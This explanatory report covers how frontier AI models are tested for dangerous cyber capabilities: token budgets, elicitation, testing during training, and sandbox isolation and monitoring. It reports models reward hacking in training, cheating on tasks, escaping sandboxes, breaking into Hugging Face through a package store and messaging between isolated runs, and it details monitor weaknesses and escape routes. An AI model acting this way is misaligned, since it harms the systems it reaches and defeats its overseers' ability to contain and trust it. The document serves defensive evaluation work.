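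The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets are already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. According to AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that tries an exploit finds out whether it worked and can correct its mistake, but one that gives medical advice usually gets no such signal.

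Cyber tasks provide this feedback. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, the range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its runs at 10 million, it would have recorded no complete takeovers, even by models capable of them.

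### One model on both sides of a threshold

The AI Security Institute used a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. When it later tested one recent model, the horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger protections for any model with a horizon of two hours or more. The threshold is hypothetical, but the measurements are real. The model reaches a third of the threshold when tested with the small budget, so the developer releases it with ordinary protections, even though it reaches twice the threshold with the large budget.

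If each doubling of the token budget multiplied the horizon by the same factor, the model crosses the two-hour threshold at roughly 16 million tokens. The budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, or about 4.3 doublings, while the horizon grew sixfold. Each doubling therefore multiplied the horizon by 6^(1/4.3), or about 1.5. At that rate, tripling the horizon from 40 minutes to two hours takes about 2.7 doublings. A developer who tested at 10 million tokens would have measured a horizon of about an hour and a half and concluded that the model was safely below the threshold.

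The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the year before the study, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the larger budget.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Testers can also try too hard on a particular task. If a tester rewrites the prompt after every failure until the model passes, the prompt probably contains some of the solution, and the score partly measures the tester's skill.

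AISI's July 2025 protocol is a checklist for rigorous elicitation. Under it, researchers first set a baseline, such as the same model with a simple prompt and standard tools, so that they can measure how much each technique adds. They choose a method of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then find and fix egregious failures, such as a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions, check that the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

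To avoid tuning to the test, the protocol applies machine learning's rules against data leakage, which happens when information about the test gets into the preparation. The standard precaution is to divide the tasks into a practice set and a held-back set. Testers improve the prompts and harness on the practice set, freeze them, and only then run the held-back tasks. They must keep solutions to those tasks out of the prompts and any fine-tuning data. The protocol also covers differences between the two sets. A harness developed on website attacks may work badly on compiled programs, and a low score there would reflect the harness more than the model.

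Some faults appear only in the final run, and testers must then decide what counts as a real failure. The Frontier Model Forum sorts problems into those that are easy to fix (such as a broken tool), limits that a particular attacker might overcome, and fundamental gaps in ability. It seems fair to repair a broken tool and rerun the task, but not to add a hint about the target, at least if the aim is to measure what the model can do alone.

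But a real attacker has no reason to follow these rules. A group that spends months on one company can rewrite its prompts after every failure and have experts steer the model past the hard parts. A score on held-back tasks fairly estimates how the model performs with a general setup but understates what such a group could achieve. AISI's protocol partly allows for this by treating attackers differently according to their technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources.

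### What a failure can show

A test result is only a lower bound on ability, because a model that failed might have succeeded with a different prompt, harness or budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that behavioural tests can never establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best elicitation method. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

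Testers also need to check a model's successes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read how a model captured a flag before counting it as evidence of the intended skill. A success can also be luck, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs.

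Elicitation can also give a model help that an attacker would lack. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues had the software report whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An attacker on a computer network gets similar feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't. Someone planning a biological weapon has far fewer chances to check an answer, so testing with this feedback could overstate the biological danger.

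A test that fails to find a capability can still support releasing a model, although the lower-bound argument, taken strictly, implies that it never could. Testers who have worked hard and found nothing have better evidence than testers who tried one prompt, and they can show how much better that evidence is.

Testers can show whether a model was still improving when its token budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and expressed the difference as a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a gain of less than one point as levelling off. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million is gaining 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its score at 50 million is well short of a ceiling. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within the budget, apparently because it lacked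 the skill to go further. A failure like this is more informative than one that occurs while the score is still rising. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more compute no longer lets a model complete new tasks.

A flat curve can understate what a model can do if testers have tried only one way of using the tokens. Longer runs barely helped on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten fresh runs and counted only the best one, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78.

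Testers can also look at where the model got stuck. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint later completed the range, but that doesn't prove the earlier one could have done so with more effort.

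Testers can use the password-locked models to check their elicitation method. If a team can recover an ability it knows is there, its failure to find an ability in a new model is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. The check is imperfect because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that ordinary training left unused. The strongest negative result would come from a low-refusal model that still failed after fine-tuning, once its performance curve had levelled off and a second team had done no better. Irregular's finding that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved an Elite challenge is hard to interpret without knowing the budgets and the reasons for failure.

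These methods work better for assessing the risk of misuse than the risk of a model acting on its own. For misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. But a misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or deliberately underperform during the test.

### Who can afford the larger budget

How much effort testers should put in depends on the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do, and those at large budgets show what well-resourced groups could do. But in cyber tests, almost anyone can afford the larger budgets. In AISI's March study, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps tests cheap and comparable, but it doesn't represent any realistic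 attacker's limit.

Testers pay more than an attacker would, because they have to run many tasks several times. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 96 short cyber tasks in AISI's full suite would cost $4,800, a small sum for a company about to release a major model. The longest tasks cost more, but even a billion tokens would cost about $850 at the rate AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

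Prices can be far lower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, and V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

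Irregular has therefore proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very small budgets this cost is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget. That makes sense for modelling criminals who want the most break-ins for their money. But a state that wants to get into one particular network may keep paying well beyond that point, so a test for that threat needs a larger budget.

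What an attacker can do probably depends more on access to the model than on money. Someone using a closed model through its public service has to get past its safeguards and usually cannot retrain it freely. Someone who has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, can remove its refusals and fine-tune it for the attack. Under OpenAI's policy, a plan to release a model's weights is therefore a reason to include fine-tuning in the tests.

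People can also get similar abilities without the original model. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. It said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it had made no special effort to elicit their full abilities. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a margin for better elicitation techniques, or to treat a test result as valid only for a limited time.

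## When to test during training

A model's abilities change throughout training, so test results from one checkpoint gradually stop applying to the current model. Testing every checkpoint thoroughly would cost too much, because good elicitation takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Developers therefore need a rule for when to start a full round of tests.

### What starts a test

A developer can test a model whenever its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, has grown by a set factor. This trigger keeps pace with a training run at any speed, but it can miss improvements that need little compute, such as a better harness. Testing at fixed intervals catches those improvements, but a fast run can start and finish between two test dates. Another option is to run a simple automatic test often and start more demanding tests when the score passes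 a set level. This works only if the score rises before the dangerous ability does. The developer can also tie tests to a planned event, such as the first internal use or the public release.

METR's comparison of safety frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, includes several rules for deciding when to test. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% on a programming benchmark. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft screens its models at least every six months and runs deeper tests only on those with frontier abilities. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already placed below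 that threshold. G42's rule saves work, but any mistake about the outside model carries over to G42's own.

The table lists the commitments of the three largest developers alongside two sets of public rules, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53.

| | What triggers an assessment or report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier model planned for release; agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only staff use them; major changes to how it offers a model | It tests a checkpoint during development only if its own forecasts point to severe risk before release |
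| Google DeepMind | The first public release; later versions with meaningful new abilities or a material gain | How big a gain counts, and when to test during training |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal one poses significantly more risk | When to run the tests behind the reports |
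| EU Code of Practice | Light tests at trigger points during development; a full assessment before release | The developer chooses the trigger points |
| California SB 53 | A published summary of risk assessments by the time of release; a summary on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The developer's own framework governs testing during training |

The larger companies have moved away from fixed numbers. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic had doubled that interval from three months so that teams wouldn't have to rush, after one round of tests in 2024 finished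 three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. This is a fair reason, since a rushed test can understate a model's abilities, but a longer interval also gives the model more time to change between tests.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the 30-day clock for an internal model starts when the company determines that the model poses significantly more risk. The clock does not limit how long staff may use the model before then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is even looser, since it says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits early testing but does not require it.

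Early testing matters most for the highest thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so a test just before release would come too late. Early testing worked for Astra, since OpenAI warned about the Critical level in August 2026, while it was still benchmarking the unreleased model. That month it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

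### How much can change between tests

If a model's time horizon doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months, the horizon could grow to 2^(t/d) times its last measured value before the next test. With a doubling time of four months and tests three months apart, that factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. To be sure of acting before the model reaches a threshold, the developer has to act when the measured horizon is about 60% of the threshold (1 ÷ 1.7), which leaves a safety margin of about 40%.

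*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives the institute's latest published doubling time for cyber tasks, 4.7 months. At that rate, growth over the three months between tests is 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.56 times. For a hypothetical threshold of two hours, the developer would have to act at 77 minutes. It also needs time to build the stronger protections. If that takes two months, the model can improve for five months after the last reassuring test. Growth over that period is about 2.1 times, so the developer has to act at 57 minutes.

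Other estimates are close to AISI's. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months since 2024, an estimate from Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
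|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 | 1.30× | 1.68× |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 5.7 | 1.44× | 2.07× |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 | 1.56× | 2.42× |
| METR, software | 4.2 | 1.64× | 2.69× |

An outdated doubling time makes the margin too small. A developer relying on AISI's November 2025 figure would have acted at 92 minutes, so a model measured at 90 minutes would have passed. At the February rate, the same line of models would reach 140 minutes three months later, well over the threshold.

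The February figure has a weakness too: it depends heavily on the token budget, which was only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found a 60% steeper trend at 50 million tokens. If the same increase applied to the February figure, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the horizon would double between quarterly tests. The figure depends much less on any single model, since leaving one out keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

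In its May analysis, AISI also could not tell how far the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded the trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The results on Zero Energy later in the year make a faster trend more plausible, though one range is not enough to estimate a doubling time.

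The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models improve in jumps, such as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Most of such a jump may happen within one training run, so a testing schedule based on the industry's average pace could miss the weeks when a model changes most. Fixed dates work better as a backup, with compute or training milestones as the main trigger for testing.

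### Forecasting from smaller models and early checkpoints

If developers could predict a large model's abilities before training it, they could prepare the right tests and protections in advance. They can already predict a model's loss very well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

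Predicting a particular dangerous ability from loss is difficult. In 2022 several researchers described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, because all-or-nothing scores can hide steady improvement.

A multi-step attack shows how this happens. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model must succeed at each one independently. With 90% reliability per step, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time (0.9^32). With 98% reliability, it does so 52% of the time (0.98^32). A tester who counts only complete attacks sees a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated by also tracking the smaller gain in per-step reliability. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the true curve will differ. The danger still rises suddenly,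 because an attacker needs the whole chain to work.

Forecasts from pretraining also miss much of the later improvement, because reinforcement learning and better tools can make an agent far more capable without a matching change in loss. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the safety buffer its policy called for, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

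A forecast for a single task can get even the direction of change wrong. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI is working on the narrower problem of using cheaper runs to forecast how a finished model would perform with a large token budget, and still lists it as an open question. Forecasts can help a developer decide when to test and which tests to have ready, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

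### The version tested and the version released

Outside testers usually need access before training is finished, so the developer may release a different version from the one they tested. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By May 2026 AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in six of ten. Chance alone could easily explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Treating the first result as final would have meant underestimating the model.

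Developers promise to test again after a significant change, but they may need a test to find out whether a change is significant. OpenAI's promise covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and Google DeepMind looks for a material increase in performance. A developer can check for such gains by running the same small, inexpensive set of automatic tests on the checkpoint the testers used and on the release candidate. A clear gap in scores is a reason to repeat the full tests. The small set has to include hard tasks, because if both versions solve every task, they get the same score even if one is more capable.

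Better harnesses and larger token budgets can also make a released model more capable, so Microsoft's six-monthly screening covers gains from tools as well as from fine-tuning. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can apply training methods that didn't exist when the model was tested, and the developer can't withdraw their copies.

### What Anthropic found during its own training runs

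Developers can also inspect a training run in progress, as well as testing the resulting model. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Each task comes with its own tools and scoring program, together called an environment. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

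Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company found that Mythos Preview, while still in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model also kept adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

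Anthropic lost only three days, which is little for a run of this size, because it noticed the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the reward hacking until late in training. A capability evaluation would probably have missed the problem in both cases, since a note to an imaginary reviewer doesn't lower a model's score.

By spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and its human reviewers could not keep up with the automatic flags. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, but training continued. During the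 freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs.

A broken task may teach a model nothing, so that share doesn't mean a tenth of the training was harmful. But these environments were in use before the freeze, so earlier training may have included them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer, and other flaws never set off a warning.

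To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can cause dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in normal training, where flawed environments are a minority. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect filtering contributed to its test incidents that summer, but it had not established this when it published the account in August.

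### Outside assessment of whole training runs

All public information about the rollback and the freeze comes from Anthropic. An outside assessor could examine a run more independently by looking at its checkpoints, its environments and scoring, samples of the model's work, and the decisions staff made when something went wrong.

The main reason for testing during training is that a model may learn to hide what it is doing. A model that began deceiving its trainers would probably do it clumsily at first and leave signs in its written reasoning. By the end of training it might be skilled enough to leave none, and tests of the final version would find nothing. The developer can also remove the signs by accident. Each time staff see a worrying behaviour, they may add training data to correct it. Each correction can be reasonable, but after many rounds they may have selected a model that still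 has the behaviour but no longer shows it where they look. An assessor who saw only the final model could not tell whether this had happened, but a record of the corrections would at least show how often it might have.

Developers examine their own training runs, but mostly under pressure to ship a useful product. They are quicker to notice reward hacking that makes a model worse at its work than a hidden problem that leaves the product looking fine. Outside examiners would have no stake in the release date and could compare practices across companies.

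Deeper assessments expose more of the developer's confidential information. In the lightest version, the developer runs an outside assessor's tests on intermediate checkpoints and shares the transcripts. A competitor could train its own model on a large collection of transcripts, but the developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. Inspecting the training data and environments reveals far more, including methods that an assessor could remember and repeat in a sentence, which only confidentiality agreements protect. Reviewing a log of decisions exposes less than inspecting the data and environments, but the assessor has to rely on the developer to keep the log honestly.

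Time is less of a problem for tests during training than for tests of the finished model, because assessors can work while training continues and need not delay the release. The harder problem is that nobody yet knows how to test well during training. Researchers have no confirmed case of a production model that hid a lasting goal of its own throughout training, so they can't check whether their methods would find one. They also can't say how many corrections are too many. They need access to real training runs to develop better methods, but developers are reluctant to grant it to people whose methods are unproven. The two sides could start with an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value, or with data from a short stretch of training in which a model's behaviour changed sharply.

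Anthropic's experience suggests an even easier first step, which is to have an outsider recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings each month. Anthropic's automatic monitors correctly flagged some of the bad environments, but its own reviewers overruled them. A monthly recheck could have caught that mistake without showing the outsider most of the training data.

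## How a test sandbox is built and watched

A sandbox for a dangerous-capability test combines several controls, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) sorts along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out onto the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation limits which other systems it can reach, including over the internet.

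Testers can set the limits on tools, host isolation and network isolation separately. A model that only answers virology questions needs no tools, so it needs little host or network isolation. An agent that attacks a practice website has to run code, so the testers depend on both kinds of isolation. At AISI, a technical lead and a senior person accountable for the risk choose the controls for each test.

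The model stays outside the sandbox. Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, receives each command from the model, runs it inside the sandbox and sends back the output. Even an agent that takes over every machine in the sandbox therefore has no direct route to the model's weights or to the program that runs the test. AISI noted that agents might one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and said it was considering defences. At the time, it was mainly concerned that agents would damage its systems by accident.

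### Containers and virtual machines

The simplest form of host isolation is a container. A program in a container has its own files and its own view of the system, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything that runs on it, according to *Isolation Levels*, a page in the manual for Hawk. Hawk is evaluation software from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine and would still have to break through the software that separates it from the physical computer.

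AISI's toolkit offers containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. METR also uses a compromise between the two, a container with a substitute kernel that handles the agent's requests so they don't reach the real kernel.

Stronger isolation makes the test computer less like an ordinary one. None of METR's hardened settings can give an agent a graphics processor, which AI research tasks often need. Those tasks have to run in an ordinary container, and METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval of commands. Some older programs won't run, and some web browsers fail because they try to build their own sandbox. Some virtual machines record every program before it starts, which can slow an agent down. In one of METR's measurements, a script that ran programs one after another started about 35 a second with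 this recording and about 410 without it.

These faults all lower the score. If a tool won't start, the model looks weaker than it would on an attacker's computer, just as it does with a poor harness. Testers can catch many of these faults by having a person work through the task in the finished sandbox before any model tries it.

### Outbound access and shared services

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes sandboxes that have no internet access by default. A sandbox can reach other machines in the same attempt and look up their addresses, but it can't reach other attempts running at the same time. Testers have to add by name any outside site they want the agent to reach. In the strict setting, the agent can normally fetch pages from that site but not upload to it. This only partly prevents information from leaving the sandbox, because even a request for a page can carry information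 out.

Testers can also give a model network access without noticing. Some developers offer web search as a feature that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises treating such a feature as network access and leaving it off in high-risk tests, unless the test is about that feature.

Agents can also escape a sandbox through shared services. They often need to install software, so testers give them an internal package store, a server that fetches software from the internet and keeps copies. In the tests that led to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the only network access the company allowed was to a store of this kind. Agents got past the store to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also used the store to exchange messages between runs that were meant to be separate.

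OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), but the store had flaws that nobody knew about. A store with a fixed set of packages and no outside connection would remove the path to the internet, but the agent couldn't fetch a tool the testers had failed to foresee, as a real attacker could. To keep runs apart, testers could also give each run its own copy of the store that the agent can't write to.

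### Passwords and keys

Each request to a model needs a key that identifies who is making it. An agent that found this key in its sandbox could use it to run more copies of the model, or to reach any other system the key gives access to. METR therefore keeps keys out of the sandbox. The trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the requests to the model, and it holds a short-lived pass instead of the developer's key.

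*Securing AI testing environments* applies the same idea to every permission in a test, advising testers to grant as few as possible and to use credentials that expire soon and that operators can revoke quickly. These limits make a test only slightly less realistic. Stolen passwords matter in many real intrusions, but testers can plant invented ones that work only on the practice network, and an agent that finds and uses them shows the same skill.

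### Live monitoring

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, and monitors can respond to what it tries to do. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as raising an alarm for any connection to an address that isn't on an approved list, while others are AI models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other model uses to plan them, alongside ordinary security monitoring.

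Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a command, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

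Monitors also make mistakes, which can distort the score. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless command in 10,000, an agent that takes 500 steps has about a 5% chance of having its run ended by a false alarm (1 − 0.9999^500), so a test with 1,000 runs would lose about 50. Advanced work on an intrusion looks more like an escape attempt than an early failure does, so the monitor would probably tend to end the runs in which the model was doing best. Testers who counted those runs as failures would underestimate the model.

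It's hard to know how many real problems a monitor misses. After an incident in which agents breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI found that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitors, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch something new. AISI also warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

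### Stopping a run

METR's software has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down at once. Tearing down the sandbox may not be enough if the agent has already reached other systems, because a program it left there can keep running. Operators also need to be able to cut off network access and revoke keys, and need to store records where the teardown won't delete them. *Securing AI testing environments* tells testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

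A person who gets an alarm needs a rule for when to act. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is quick for a person, but a fast agent can do a lot in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took a little over five hours, about ten times as long. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

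Response time also leaves out the period before anyone notices an incident. AISI discovered its own July 2026 incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems, and contained it within roughly an hour. Agents had already acted outside their task before that discovery.

### One evaluation from set-up to shutdown

Suppose a testing firm plans 1,000 runs of an unreleased model on a set of cyber tasks, with the model's cyber safeguards off. The staff build the practice networks from virtual machines, allow no outbound access and keep all keys outside. They also make sure the invented company under attack doesn't share a name with a real one. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder to tell what was part of the exercise.

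The staff next check the isolation by starting one small run, trying to reach outside addresses from within it, and comparing what the sandbox can reach with what they intended. Anthropic's rules for outside testers then call for the model under test to look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely, and the escape attempt takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

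Anthropic recommends an extended check of the sandbox, in which the model tries to escape under supervision before the test. If the model can find a way out in 1% of attempts, a check of 30 attempts has a 74% chance of missing it (0.99^30), and a test of 1,000 runs would then produce about ten escapes. A check of 300 attempts lowers the chance of missing it to 5%. But if the model finds a way out only once in 1,000 attempts, 300 attempts would still miss it about three times in four, and the test would have a 63% chance of at least one escape. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a model whose task is to escape should try harder than one with other work to do, but the test still needs a monitor even if the check finds no way out.

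The staff must also confirm that each task can be solved, which they can do by having someone complete it by the intended route, on the same machines and with the same tools. When a target is offline or a task is broken, agents often look for another way to finish and are more likely to go outside the agreed limits. OpenAI found a similar pattern in the exercises that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages during the break-in. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible, but agents that were stuck had the most reason to look for another way to finish.

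Testers cannot always confirm in advance that the most ambitious tests have a solution. AISI planted no weak route in Zero Energy, for example, so nobody could have known beforehand that it was solvable. In such tests, testers can at least tell the agent that stopping and reporting failure is acceptable. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and stop safely.

Before the run, the staff write down the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic asks testers to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of a simulation. The instruction still applies if a set-up error leaves the network open.

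In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Even if the tendency fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, the firm should still expect about one case in its 1,000 runs.

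During the test, the monitor has the same statement of scope and watches the model's reasoning, its commands and its network traffic. If a run leaves the agreed scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person. The staff should probably then stop the other runs too until they know the cause, since every run uses the same set-up and may have the same flaw.

After testing, the staff revoke the keys, delete the machines and review the records, including those of runs that set off no alarm. They report stopped runs separately from failures. Reading every record by hand would take too long, so AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

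### When a test needs the internet

Testers disagree about how often a realistic test needs the live internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is at times critical, since an attacker might, for example, read about a company's staff or look up a software flaw described the day before. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think models with the strongest cyber abilities may need test environments that are completely cut off.

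Agents often use the internet only for manuals and common tools, so testers can save copies of the useful pages and software beforehand and put them inside the sandbox. No network traffic needs to leave, and the testers can remove any page that reveals the answer. But the agent can find only what someone thought to save. An approved list of live sites gives it current information but keeps a path to the outside open. Testers can also build an imitation of the internet inside the range, with its own websites and email. This suits tests of attacks that begin by deceiving people, but it takes a lot of work and may look artificial to a capable model.

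Testers can still learn a lot offline, as AISI did with Zero Energy. An offline success shows that the ability exists, since an attacker with internet access would have at least as many options, but a model that fails offline may only have lacked a document or a tool. It therefore makes sense to run every test offline first and consider live access only for tasks where the lack of internet could explain a failure and the result would affect a decision.

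Even then, the testers need to show that they can control the run. Before an outside firm tests an unreleased model with internet access, Anthropic works with the firm to determine whether its testers can reliably detect and halt runs that go beyond the declared scope. The condition is sensible but will be hardest to meet for the most capable models, for which developers most want realistic results.

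Complete disconnection is also a practical problem for outside firms, which usually reach an unreleased model through a connection to the developer's servers. A firm can keep that connection out of the sandbox, as METR does, but it can't disconnect the whole test system unless the developer gives it the model's weights.

### What changed in late 2026

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it needed several. AISI and OpenAI also added layers after their own incidents. In November the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber security, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests where agents can run code or reach networks, or where testers have reduced a model's safeguards.

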